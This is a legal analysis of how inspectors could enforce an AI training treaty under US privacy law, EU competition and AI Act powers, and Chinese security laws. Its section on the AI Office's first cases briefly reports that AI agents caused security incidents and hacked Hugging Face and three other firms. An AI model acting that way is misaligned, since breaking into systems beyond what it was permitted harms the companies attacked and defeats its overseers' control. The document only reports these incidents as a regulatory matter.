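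Inspectors would need to look at content if the treaty restricted what models may learn or what people may do with them. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website includes access to training data, which would therefore raise more privacy problems than a simple limit on operations.

### The Stored Communications Act

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, codified in the US Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, bars communications and cloud companies that serve the public from knowingly giving the contents of customers' communications to anyone, or customer records to a government agency. The exceptions include the customer's consent and emergencies that threaten someone's life, but none is specifically for treaty inspectors.

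The government can compel disclosure, including of data held abroad, but it needs different legal papers for different data. The US Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets these requirements:

| What officials want | What they need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment method, session times and types of service | An administrative subpoena |
| Other customer records | The customer's consent, a criminal-procedure warrant, or a court order based on specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation |
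| Contents of communications | A criminal-procedure warrant; for some stored data, the text also allows a subpoena or court order if the customer gets notice |

The subpoena list does not clearly include the number of chips a customer used, so a regulator on a routine inspection could learn when a developer used a cloud service but perhaps not how much computing it did. An administrative warrant would probably not help, because the Act requires a warrant issued under the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Congress could solve this by adding chip-hours to the subpoena list.

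The Act already helps inspectors by requiring a provider to preserve records for 90 days at a government agency's request while officials seek a court order or other legal demand. Officials can extend this by another 90 days.

The Act's ban on volunteering customer records covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", which it defines as a US federal, state or local body. A cloud provider could therefore give usage records to an international agency more freely than to the Commerce Department, although the ban would matter again if an American escort received a copy.

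The Act protects customers' data, which can include their conversations with a chatbot, but it doesn't prevent officials from asking a developer for its own training run records. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that police already appear to be using warrants under the Act to get chatbot data. However, part of the Act protects stored content only if the provider may not access it for purposes beyond storage and processing, so a developer that trains new models on its users' chats might fall outside that part.

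### The third-party doctrine after *Chatrie*

Congress can amend the Stored Communications Act, but it cannot remove users' rights under the Fourth Amendment. For decades those rights seemed weak for data held by companies because, under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the phone numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979).

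In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone companies' records of where a customer's phone had been. Police had ordered a company to hand over seven days of these records without a warrant. The Court reasoned that the records revealed too much about a person's life, and that people cannot really choose whether to share them, since modern life requires a phone.

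In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the scene, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that this was not a search, because Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service and the police had seen only two hours of his data. The US Supreme Court rejected both arguments on June 29. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, which four other justices joined in full. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons, and three justices dissented.

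Kagan compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even though Google stores them. Chatbot conversations fit that description well, because they can be as revealing as emails and users return to old ones for their own purposes. No federal court appeared to have ruled on chatbot histories by May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. A court would now probably find that officials who demand identifiable chats are conducting a search. The main contrary example is a Pennsylvania ruling from before *Chatrie*, noted by the lawyer William Fallon, that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

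Chip usage records look more like the bank records in *Miller*. The provider creates them to bill customers and run its machines. They show how much computing a company bought and reveal little about anyone's private life.

*Chatrie* also matters for inspections that start with anonymous logs. Google first gave the police location data without names, then more data on some of the phones, and finally three users' identities. The police chose whom to pursue at each stage. The Court left the warrant's validity to the appeals court, but Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor thought at least the last two stages were invalid. An AI statute would be safer if inspectors could learn who wrote a conversation only with a judge's approval or under a rule fixed in advance.

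### Lu's argument about encrypted work

In *Compute Monitoring* (2025), Lisa Lu argues that the government may be conducting an unconstitutional search if it makes cloud providers inspect customers' encrypted work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt files with keys that the provider doesn't hold. They also offer "confidential computing", which protects data even while chips are processing it. Lu reasons that customers who use these tools have taken deliberate steps to keep others out, much like someone who locks a briefcase.

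The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so Lu also has to explain why it would apply to a search by Amazon. Courts have allowed internet companies to search users' files for images of child abuse and report them, partly because the law requires companies to report what they find but not to search. If a statute ordered a cloud provider to examine training data it would otherwise never see, the provider would be searching without a business reason of its own, and a court could treat it as the government's agent.

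The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a constitutional right to privacy because it resembles writing in a code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu responds that people can learn a foreign language but cannot guess a good encryption key. *Chatrie*, decided after Lu wrote, strengthens her position because Kagan's examples of private material did not depend on encryption.

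But, as Lu accepts, the argument does not apply to monitoring that reads only usage totals. Encryption does not hide how many chips a customer rented or for how long. The provider already has those figures, so it can report them without searching the customer's files, and the third-party doctrine probably still covers them.

Inspectors cannot tell from usage totals whether an encrypted job trained a model or served one, but they can ask the developer, which has the keys. A company, unlike an individual, has no right to refuse on the ground that its records might incriminate it. With a proper warrant or subpoena, the government could therefore get what it needs without making the cloud provider build a way around its own encryption.

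Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write decryption software would violate its freedom of speech. Apple raised this question in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts resolved it, and it remains unsettled. Lu thinks a duty to report plain facts, such as the time and size of a training run, would survive a free speech challenge. A duty to judge whether a customer's model could help hackers, as the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 for foreign customers, would be more vulnerable. This is a good reason to define a treaty's reporting duties by chip-hours or operations instead of dangerous capabilities.

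### Disclosure under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. This includes the name of the engineer who started a job and most conversations with users, but usually not a company's total chip-hours.

A company needs a legal ground to disclose personal data. Users' consent is impractical, because inspectors would need it from millions of people, who could withdraw it. Inspections could more easily rely on two other grounds, a company's legal obligation to disclose the data and a public authority's need to process it for an official task. Both grounds need a basis in EU or member state law, so an American statute would not be enough, and European lawmakers would have to write the inspectors' access into their own law. Users often discuss their health, religion, politics or sex life with chatbots,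 and to cover such data, that law would also have to serve a substantial public interest and include specific safeguards.

The GDPR's rule of data minimization limits disclosure to what is necessary for the purpose. If inspectors can confirm from usage totals that a developer stayed below the limit, they would have trouble justifying a demand for users' conversations. The regulation's preamble adds that authorities' requests should be reasoned and occasional, and should not cover an entire filing system, so a permanent feed of every chat would be very hard to defend.

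Article 48 of the GDPR recognizes a demand for personal data from a court or authority outside the EU only if it rests on an international agreement with the EU or a member state, although the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad may still apply. An AI treaty could be that agreement if it covered data requests. Without one, a company that sent European users' chats to a US regulator could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Article 48 mentions only other countries' authorities, but a transfer to an international agency would still need a legal ground and adequate protection for the data. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the government's approval.

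### The fight over ChatGPT logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and later sought a large number of ChatGPT conversation logs to see whether the model had reproduced its articles. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of these logs, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

The Times initially demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The Decoder reported that the Times later asked for 120 million and that OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. The sample was random, covered consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, and excluded business customers, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025).

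OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered the company to produce all 20 million, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). OpenAI complied. In March, Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million output logs, Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

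These orders show that a US court may prefer a complete sample to one the company has filtered, but they do not settle what a government may demand, because they were issued under the rules for evidence in private lawsuits. Treaty inspectors would also worry about filtering, but a European regulator would have to explain why a targeted search was not enough.

Inspectors would rarely need 20 million conversations. If one chat in 10,000 showed a forbidden use, a random sample of about 46,000 would have a 99% chance of including at least one. For a use that appeared in one chat in a million, the same chance would require a sample of about 4.6 million. The company should have to finalize its full list of logs before inspectors choose the random numbers, so that it cannot remove incriminating conversations afterwards.

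Even a sample of 20 million logs is too large for people to read. Some logs exceed 5,000 words. If a tenth were that long, those alone would contain 10 billion words, and one person reading without a break would need about 76 years. Inspectors would have to search the logs with software, which could run on the developer's premises and show inspectors only the matches.

OpenAI removed names, passwords and other identifying details before it handed over the chats, but the remaining text can still be sensitive even if it doesn't name the user. In a filing quoted by *OpenAI slams court order*, the company gave the example of a reporter who uses ChatGPT to help prepare an article.

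Distinctive text can also identify the person who wrote it. In September 2025, US investigators obtained a warrant for the account of a ChatGPT user they knew only by an online nickname. The user had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the warrant used that prompt to specify the account. An intelligence service that already knew something a dissident had typed could search anonymous logs for the same words.

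The risk was small in the copyright case. A court's protective order allowed only the newspapers' lawyers and experts to receive the data, and lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* saw almost no threat of re-identification. An American judge can punish a lawyer who breaks such an order, but a foreign inspector with immunity could go home unpunished, which is another reason to let inspectors take away only counts and test results.

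## European powers over business premises and AI providers

Officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enter a company's offices without a warrant to look for evidence of price-fixing. Since August 2026 they have also been able to order a frontier developer to let them test its model, with access to the weights if the test requires it. Both powers come from EU regulations, which bind companies directly in every member state without national implementing legislation. But the regulations are separate, and the Commission cannot enter a building to check whether a developer has obeyed the rules on models.

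### How a dawn raid works

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) governs the European Commission's unannounced competition inspections, which lawyers call dawn raids. The Commission must first adopt a decision that states the subject and purpose of the inspection, the starting date, the penalties for refusing and the company's right to challenge the decision in court. It must consult the competition authority of the country concerned, but it does not need a judge's approval.

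A company must submit to an inspection ordered in this way, as the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections* (2024) tells businesses. Officials arrive with a written authorization that names each of them. Under Article 20 they may then:

- enter any premises, land or vehicles of the company;
- examine business records on any medium, and copy them;
- seal rooms and records for as long as the inspection requires;
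- ask any employee to explain facts or documents, and record the answers.

The Commission also expects the company's technicians to help, for example by blocking email accounts, disconnecting computers from the network and giving officials administrator rights. AI inspectors would need much the same help in a data center.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Orkem v Commission* (1989) that a company must answer factual questions but need not admit an infringement. Officials can demand explanations on the spot, but a formal interview elsewhere requires the person's consent. Letters to and from independent lawyers about the company's defense are confidential, but the court refused to extend this protection to in-house lawyers in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010). Advice from a frontier developer's in-house lawyers about a training run would therefore be open to inspectors.

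If the company resists, the member state must help the officials get in, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's approval before police use force, and the Commission can apply for it in advance. The judge checks that the Commission's inspection decision is genuine and that the force planned is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may ask what the Commission suspects and why, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the Commission's file. Private homes have stronger protection under Article 21. The Commission must reasonably suspect that the home contains relevant business records, and a national judge must approve the search beforehand.

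### What obstruction costs

Under Article 23, the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for refusing an inspection, producing incomplete records, giving misleading answers or breaking a seal. It can add a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €200 million, plus daily penalties of about €2.7 million, which would total €1 billion over a year. Under the American nuclear inspection Act, the same company would face penalties of about $9 million a year.

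The best-known fine, €38 million, was for a broken plastic seal at the Munich office of E.ON Energie, a power company. In May 2006 inspectors locked documents in a room there overnight and sealed the door. The next morning the seal showed the word "VOID", which appears when someone peels it off. E.ON suggested that vibrations or a cleaning fluid might have caused this, but the Commission imposed the fine in 2008, and the EU's courts upheld it in 2010 and 2012. The Commission did not have to prove that anyone had entered the room or taken a document. The same rule would suit seals on server racks, because inspectors could rarely prove what had happened behind a broken seal.

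The Commission can also fine companies for deleting data. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee, after learning of an inspection, had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

### The limits set by courts

Hoechst, a German chemical company, turned European Commission inspectors away in January 1987 because they had no warrant. A German court at first refused to issue one, and the inspectors did not get in until April. In *Hoechst v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the right to respect for the home does not cover business premises, but that EU law still protects companies against arbitrary or disproportionate intrusion. It also held that Commission officials may not force their way in without the help of the national authorities.

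The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, took a different view in *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), holding that the right to respect for the home can protect a company's offices. In November 1985, French officials had raided 56 road-building companies at once and taken several thousand documents, without a judge's approval. The court found that France had violated this right because the officials' powers were so wide and had so few safeguards.

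Later that year, in *Roquette Frères*, the Court of Justice took account of that ruling. It required the Commission to tell the national judge what it suspects and to describe its evidence in general terms. The judge still may not see the evidence itself. The 2003 Regulation put this compromise into law.

Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, then argued that the Commission should need a judge's permission before every raid. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice disagreed, because EU courts can review both the law and the facts afterwards. But it annulled two of the three inspection decisions. Before the first raid, the Commission had told its inspectors about a second suspicion that the first inspection decision did not mention. They found documents about it, which the Commission used to order two more raids. The Commission may follow up evidence of matters outside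 an inspection decision only if its inspectors find it by chance.

Two rulings about Nexans, a French cable maker, concern the scope of a search. In 2012 the General Court, which hears these cases first, found that the Commission had reasonable grounds to suspect collusion over high-voltage underwater and underground cables but not over other electric cables, and it annulled the inspection decision for those other cables. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could copy the contents of employees' hard drives and continue searching them in Brussels with the company's lawyers present. The second ruling would worry an AI developer because a copied drive could contain training code or weights.

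In the Intermarché rulings of March 2023, the Court of Justice annulled the decisions under which the Commission had searched the offices of Intermarché and Casino, two French supermarket groups. It held that the Commission could not rely on its conversations with their suppliers because it had not properly recorded them. In January 2025 the General Court rejected a similar challenge by Red Bull, the energy drink maker. That July it partly annulled an order to inspect the tire maker Michelin, because the Commission lacked enough evidence for part of the period under suspicion.

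These cases all assume that the Commission suspects the company of something. A routine treaty inspection would start without suspicion, as in the United States. The closest European precedent is Article 17 of the Regulation, which allows inspections during an inquiry into a whole sector of the economy. In January 2008 the Commission opened an inquiry into the pharmaceutical industry with surprise visits to several drug companies. It said it did not suspect those companies of any particular wrongdoing. It wanted information that companies could easily hide or destroy, and a regulator could say the same of chip usage records. But a sector inquiry must start from signs that something is restricting competition, so the Commission could not use one to check compliance with a limit on training.

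### Review after the raid

A company can challenge a Commission inspection decision in the General Court within two months, but the challenge does not stop the inspection, which usually lasts only a few days. If the company wins, the Commission cannot use what it found. In the US, by contrast, a company facing an ordinary administrative search must have a chance to seek review by a neutral decision-maker before it is penalized for refusing.

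The European approach makes surprise inspections much easier, but it gives companies a slow remedy. Deutsche Bahn waited four years for its final ruling and Intermarché waited six. A ruling after six years can still help a supermarket accused of fixing prices, because it can stop the Commission from fining it on tainted evidence, but it would do little for a developer whose weights had leaked in the meantime. Pilon's objection to replacing injunctions with compensation applies here too, although the EU must pay for damage its own officials cause.

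The Commission published an evaluation of the Regulation in 2024 and began consulting on a revision in July 2025, partly to adapt its powers to digital records. One weakness under discussion was that the Commission cannot compel anyone to attend an interview. This would matter for AI inspections, which may depend on former employees' accounts of a training run. The 2003 rules remain in force for now.

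### What the AI Act lets the Commission demand

The EU's 2024 AI Act creates its own investigative powers. The Act calls a company that develops a model and puts it on the market the model's "provider". This includes the frontier developers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers, would normally begin an investigation by requesting documents.

Under *Article 91*, the European Commission can request the technical documentation that every developer must prepare, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must state how much computation was used in training, which is the most important number under a treaty limiting training. The Commission can therefore already demand this number for models on the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2, 2025.

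If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows testing to check whether the developer complies with the Act or to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The AI Office must first consult a board of member states' representatives. It can access the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

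According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that testing revealed, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it. Ignoring such a request can lead to a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies to withholding documents or access as well as to breaking the substantive rules. The fine for refusing a test could thus be three times as large as the fine for refusing a dawn raid.

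The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The threshold is ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a treaty, so a training run could break such a treaty without triggering the notice.

### What changed in August 2026

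The duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release, because Article 92 does not mention timing and the Act generally applies to models that developers place on the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the powers as including pre-release evaluation.

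The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets detailed rules that go further than the wording of Article 92 might suggest. The Commission may demand the weights, the source code, internal versions of the model and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may inspect and change the system's state during testing, and ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the test.

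The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the testers' activity. This would help treaty inspectors keep their test questions secret, but the developer would lose the record it would use to check whether a tester had copied something. The rules do not settle whether the Commission may take its own copy of the weights, so a developer would want the decision ordering access to require that testing take place on the developer's own machines.

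Outside experts must be independent of the developer, and the Commission reviews any contracts they had with it or with other developers over at least the previous 12 months. This partly addresses the concern that inspectors might work for a competitor, but the rule covers only past contracts and does not forbid new jobs. The developer may object to an expert in writing. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages.

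The Commission may keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before opening formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. This is the strongest sign in the rules that the Commission expects to act before a model is released.

### Can the AI Office enter a building?

The AI Office almost certainly cannot enter a provider's premises to check compliance with the rules on models. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not mention premises. EU laws that let officials enter buildings also have provisions on seals, police and judges, and the articles on models have none. The implementing rules refer to access to "the infrastructure used for hosting" a model, but they can only fill in the details of Article 92, which concerns technical access to the model. The AI Office can therefore probably demand a login to the servers,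 but not entry to the data center.

The rules are different for AI systems, meaning the products built on models. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, added a detailed power of inspection to the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the start of the AI Office's new enforcement tools to August 2. For some AI systems, the original Act had already given the Office the general powers of a market surveillance authority, an agency that checks whether products on sale are safe. The Omnibus spelled out those powers and limited them.

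The Omnibus, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

For these systems, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets officials enter business premises, examine and copy records and data, question staff and seal rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help the officials, and a judge's role is as narrow as in a competition case. The powers deliberately resemble those in competition law, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* made the same comparison for a draft by member states' governments. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and to give access to its AI system. A company that refuses can be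 fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can face daily penalties like those for dawn raids.

Treaty inspectors would find three gaps in this power.

The first is that an inspection under Article 75a has to concern the rules on AI systems. The main ones now in force ban certain practices and require companies to label AI-generated content. The rules on high-risk systems start only in December 2027 and August 2028. None of these rules limits training. Officials who entered OpenAI's Dublin office to check labels might come across evidence about a model, and the Omnibus allows them to use what they collect for any purpose of the AI Act. But if they had entered hoping to find that evidence, OpenAI could cite *Deutsche Bahn* against them.

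Second, the premises must be in the EU and belong to "the operator concerned", so a cloud provider's data hall might not count. The older EU law on product safety is broader and covers any premises a company uses for its business. However, the preamble to the Omnibus says that the AI Office may not use a general power to get around the limits of a specific one.

The third difference is who may enter. Competition inspectors can bring "other accompanying persons" whom the Commission authorizes, which could include a foreign technical expert. Article 75a gives the power of entry to "the officials of the AI Office". It lets the Office appoint outside experts to help with monitoring, but it does not say that they may enter the premises.

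EU lawmakers could close these gaps by amending Article 75a to cover models, cloud providers' premises and treaty inspectors. The amendment would adapt a procedure that courts have tested for almost forty years, so Europe is closer than the United States to having a usable inspection law for AI.

### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online platforms, already gives the European Commission a broader inspection power. This power covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 69 lets the Commission enter their premises and require explanations of their algorithms, data handling and computer systems. The Commission can also inspect the premises of other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement, which could include a cloud provider. A separate article lets it order access to databases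 and algorithms.

| Power | Competition law | Digital Services Act | AI Act, for AI systems | AI Act, for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the company's premises | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU | No |
| Entering a cloud provider's premises | Yes, if necessary for the case | Yes, if it may have relevant information | Doubtful | No |
| Questioning staff on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Testing algorithms or models | No specific power | Yes | Yes | Yes, including with the weights |
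| Maximum fine for refusing | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| Daily penalties | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear power |

The last row reflects a drafting oddity. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when it sets "the fine or periodic penalty payment", but gives it power to impose only fines.

A chatbot with a search function can fall under both Acts. OpenAI reported about 120 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. Once the Commission designates such a service as a very large search engine, it can inspect the company under the Digital Services Act. It could not easily use the findings to investigate the model under the other Act, because, according to the Omnibus's preamble, officials may use information gathered under one Act to enforce the other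 only if the company agrees.

### The first cases

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent those requests to developers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for answering with false information. The Omnibus copied that rule for AI systems. For models, Article 91 has no such exception and the developer "shall supply the information requested", so a developer would be unwise to ignore a request.

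In September, after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) caused security incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The next month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic as the first test of the EU's AI rules.

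*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in these cases. If an agent runs on an unreleased model that the developer is still testing, the developer could argue that it has placed nothing on the market. The Commission could reply that assessing and reducing systemic risk is a continuing duty that starts during development. Unless a treaty covered training itself, it would face the same dispute over models that a company trains only for its own use.

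*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. It was still assessing their replies on December 6. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal proceedings could open that month over agents that had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. So far the AI Office appears to have used only its power to request information. No public record shows it demanding a model's weights, or entering a company's offices under Article 75a.

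### A developer with no staff or servers in Europe

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A developer from outside the EU must usually appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years and must give it to the AI Office on request. The Office can therefore get the developer's declared training figures without leaving Europe, though it may have no independent way to check them.

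Article 92 also lets the Commission test a model in California through a remote connection. The power of entry under Article 75a applies only within the EU, so EU officials may not search a building in Virginia without American permission. A company with even a small European office is more exposed to EU demands for data held abroad. In 2024 the General Court's president declined to suspend a Commission demand that the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, produce emails stored in China.

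Fines are harder to collect from a developer with no presence in Europe. The Commission's decisions are enforceable in the courts of every member state, but an American court would probably not enforce a foreign government's penalty. The Commission would have to collect from the developer's assets within the EU, including customers' payments, or rely on its power to take the model off the European market.

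That last power is a serious threat to developers that sell subscriptions, because they can lose their European customers immediately. It has much less effect on developers that publish their weights for free, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded. A developer can also avoid it by never offering the model in Europe. If a company in Virginia trained a model beyond a treaty's limit and kept it for its own research there, the AI Office would have no right even to request the documents.

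## The Chinese state's powers over technology companies

Chinese officials can enter almost any company in China, copy its records and question its staff without asking a judge. The European Commission does not need a judge's approval for a surprise inspection either, but companies have persuaded EU courts to annul its decisions. In China the agency that wants access usually approves its own request, and a company has little chance of stopping it. The Chinese government could therefore open a data center to treaty inspectors within hours. But Chinese law makes it dangerous for a company to show anything to foreigners, and other countries would have few ways to check whether the inspectors had seen everything.

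### Five sources of power

| Law | What officials can do | Who authorizes it | How a company can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Articles 14, 16 and 17 | Demand help, enter restricted places, take files, requisition buildings | The intelligence agencies, under internal state rules | Complain to the authorities (Article 27) |
| Cybersecurity Law, Articles 30, 41, 51 and 58 | Inspect, demand technical help, summon managers | Internet regulators and police | Challenge a fine under general administrative law |
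| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Obtain data | Police and state security, after "strict approval procedures" | The same, but security review decisions are final (Article 24) |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Articles 25, 26 and 28 | Examine devices and records, search suspected premises | The head of a state security office at city level or above | Ask for official reconsideration, then sue (Article 68) |
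| Generative AI measures, Article 19 | Inspect, demand explanations of training data and algorithms | Internet regulators and other ministries | Challenge a penalty under general administrative law |

The National People's Congress's *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) has the broadest wording. Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence officers with the right approval and papers may enter restricted places and take files. They may also requisition buildings and set up their own equipment there, though they must pay for using them. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Du and Yu (2020), in *China Laws Portal*, list the version amended in April 2018 as in force.

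The Cybersecurity Law is better suited to ordinary inspections. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives the text in force since January. The law requires network operators to cooperate with lawful inspections and give technical help to police and state security. Network operators include a network's owners, its managers and anyone who provides services through it, so the law covers both a cloud provider and a developer renting its machines. American and European inspectors would often need separate authority over each.

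Operators must also keep network logs for at least six months. These would help inspectors investigate past computing work if they showed how many chips each customer used, but the law does not specify whether they must. Regulators can run spot checks on "critical information infrastructure", such as telecommunications and power systems, and some large data centers might qualify.

The fine for obstructing an inspection is small. Under Article 70, a company that refuses to correct its behavior pays 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $74,000), and the managers responsible can be fined up to 100,000 yuan each (JETRO, *国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度*, 2026, Japanese translation).

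The Data Security Law sets the same maximum penalty for a company that refuses to give data to police or state security (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, lets state security officers examine a company's electronic equipment and software. If they find a security risk and the company will not fix it, they can seal or seize the equipment. They can search premises only when investigating suspected espionage. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun's guide *Navigating China's National Security Compliance* explains that state security agencies are both administrative enforcers and criminal investigators. An official who finds evidence of a crime during an inspection therefore does not have to hand the case to another agency.

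The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI come closest to what treaty inspectors would want. Article 19 requires a developer to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, how people labeled it, and how its algorithms work, and to provide technical support and data. But Article 2 exempts models that a company develops without offering them to the public in China. A developer that broke a treaty's training limit and kept the model for itself would fall outside the measures, much as it might escape the EU's AI Act. Chinese officials could still use one of the other laws.

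None of these laws was written to enforce a limit on AI training, and Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law forbids regulators from using the information they collect for any purpose except cybersecurity. An American company could sue over the use of a law for a purpose it wasn't written for, and might win. A Chinese company can also sue an agency over a fine or seizure, but the agency's decision normally stays in force during the lawsuit. Chinese courts also refuse cases about "acts of state" in defense and foreign affairs, and the government could argue that a treaty inspection is an act of state.

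### What officials have done at named companies

The ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York on June 30, 2021, reportedly after regulators had urged it to wait. Two days later, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review. On July 16, officials from seven agencies, including the police, state security and the tax authority, moved into Didi's offices. A year later, the regulator fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The regulator said Didi's handling of data had seriously endangered national security but kept the details secret. Didi publicly accepted the decision.

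The rules on cybersecurity reviews at that time mainly covered equipment and services bought by operators of critical infrastructure. The government extended them to companies like Didi only afterwards. Officials evidently did not regard the text as a firm limit, and Didi did not contest their reading in court. The fine was about 16,000 times the maximum for refusing an inspection, because the regulator could penalize the company under several laws at once. A Chinese company considering refusing entry has to think about everything else the government could do to it.

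Officials have visited AI developers too. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, a Financial Times article from July 2024, reported that the internet regulator was testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of a Hangzhou company said a special team came to the office and conducted its audit in a conference room. The officials were checking mainly for politically unacceptable answers, which does not require counting chips or tracing a training run. But a regulator that already sends staff to test models could learn these tasks more easily than one without that experience.

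Officials have made similar visits to foreign companies. In 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American investigations company, and detained five Chinese employees. State security officers also searched several offices of Capvision, a consultancy that connects investors with industry experts, and state television broadcast the raids. Capvision collected information about Chinese industries for clients, many of them foreign, and a treaty inspector would do rather similar work.

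### How far does the intelligence law reach?

Scholars disagree about whether the intelligence law lets the state order a company to do anything. Tanner (2017) wrote in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law creates "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* considers a narrower reading of one article, under which only terrorists, spies and dissidents would be targets, but finds that the 2017 counter-espionage rules point to a broader one.

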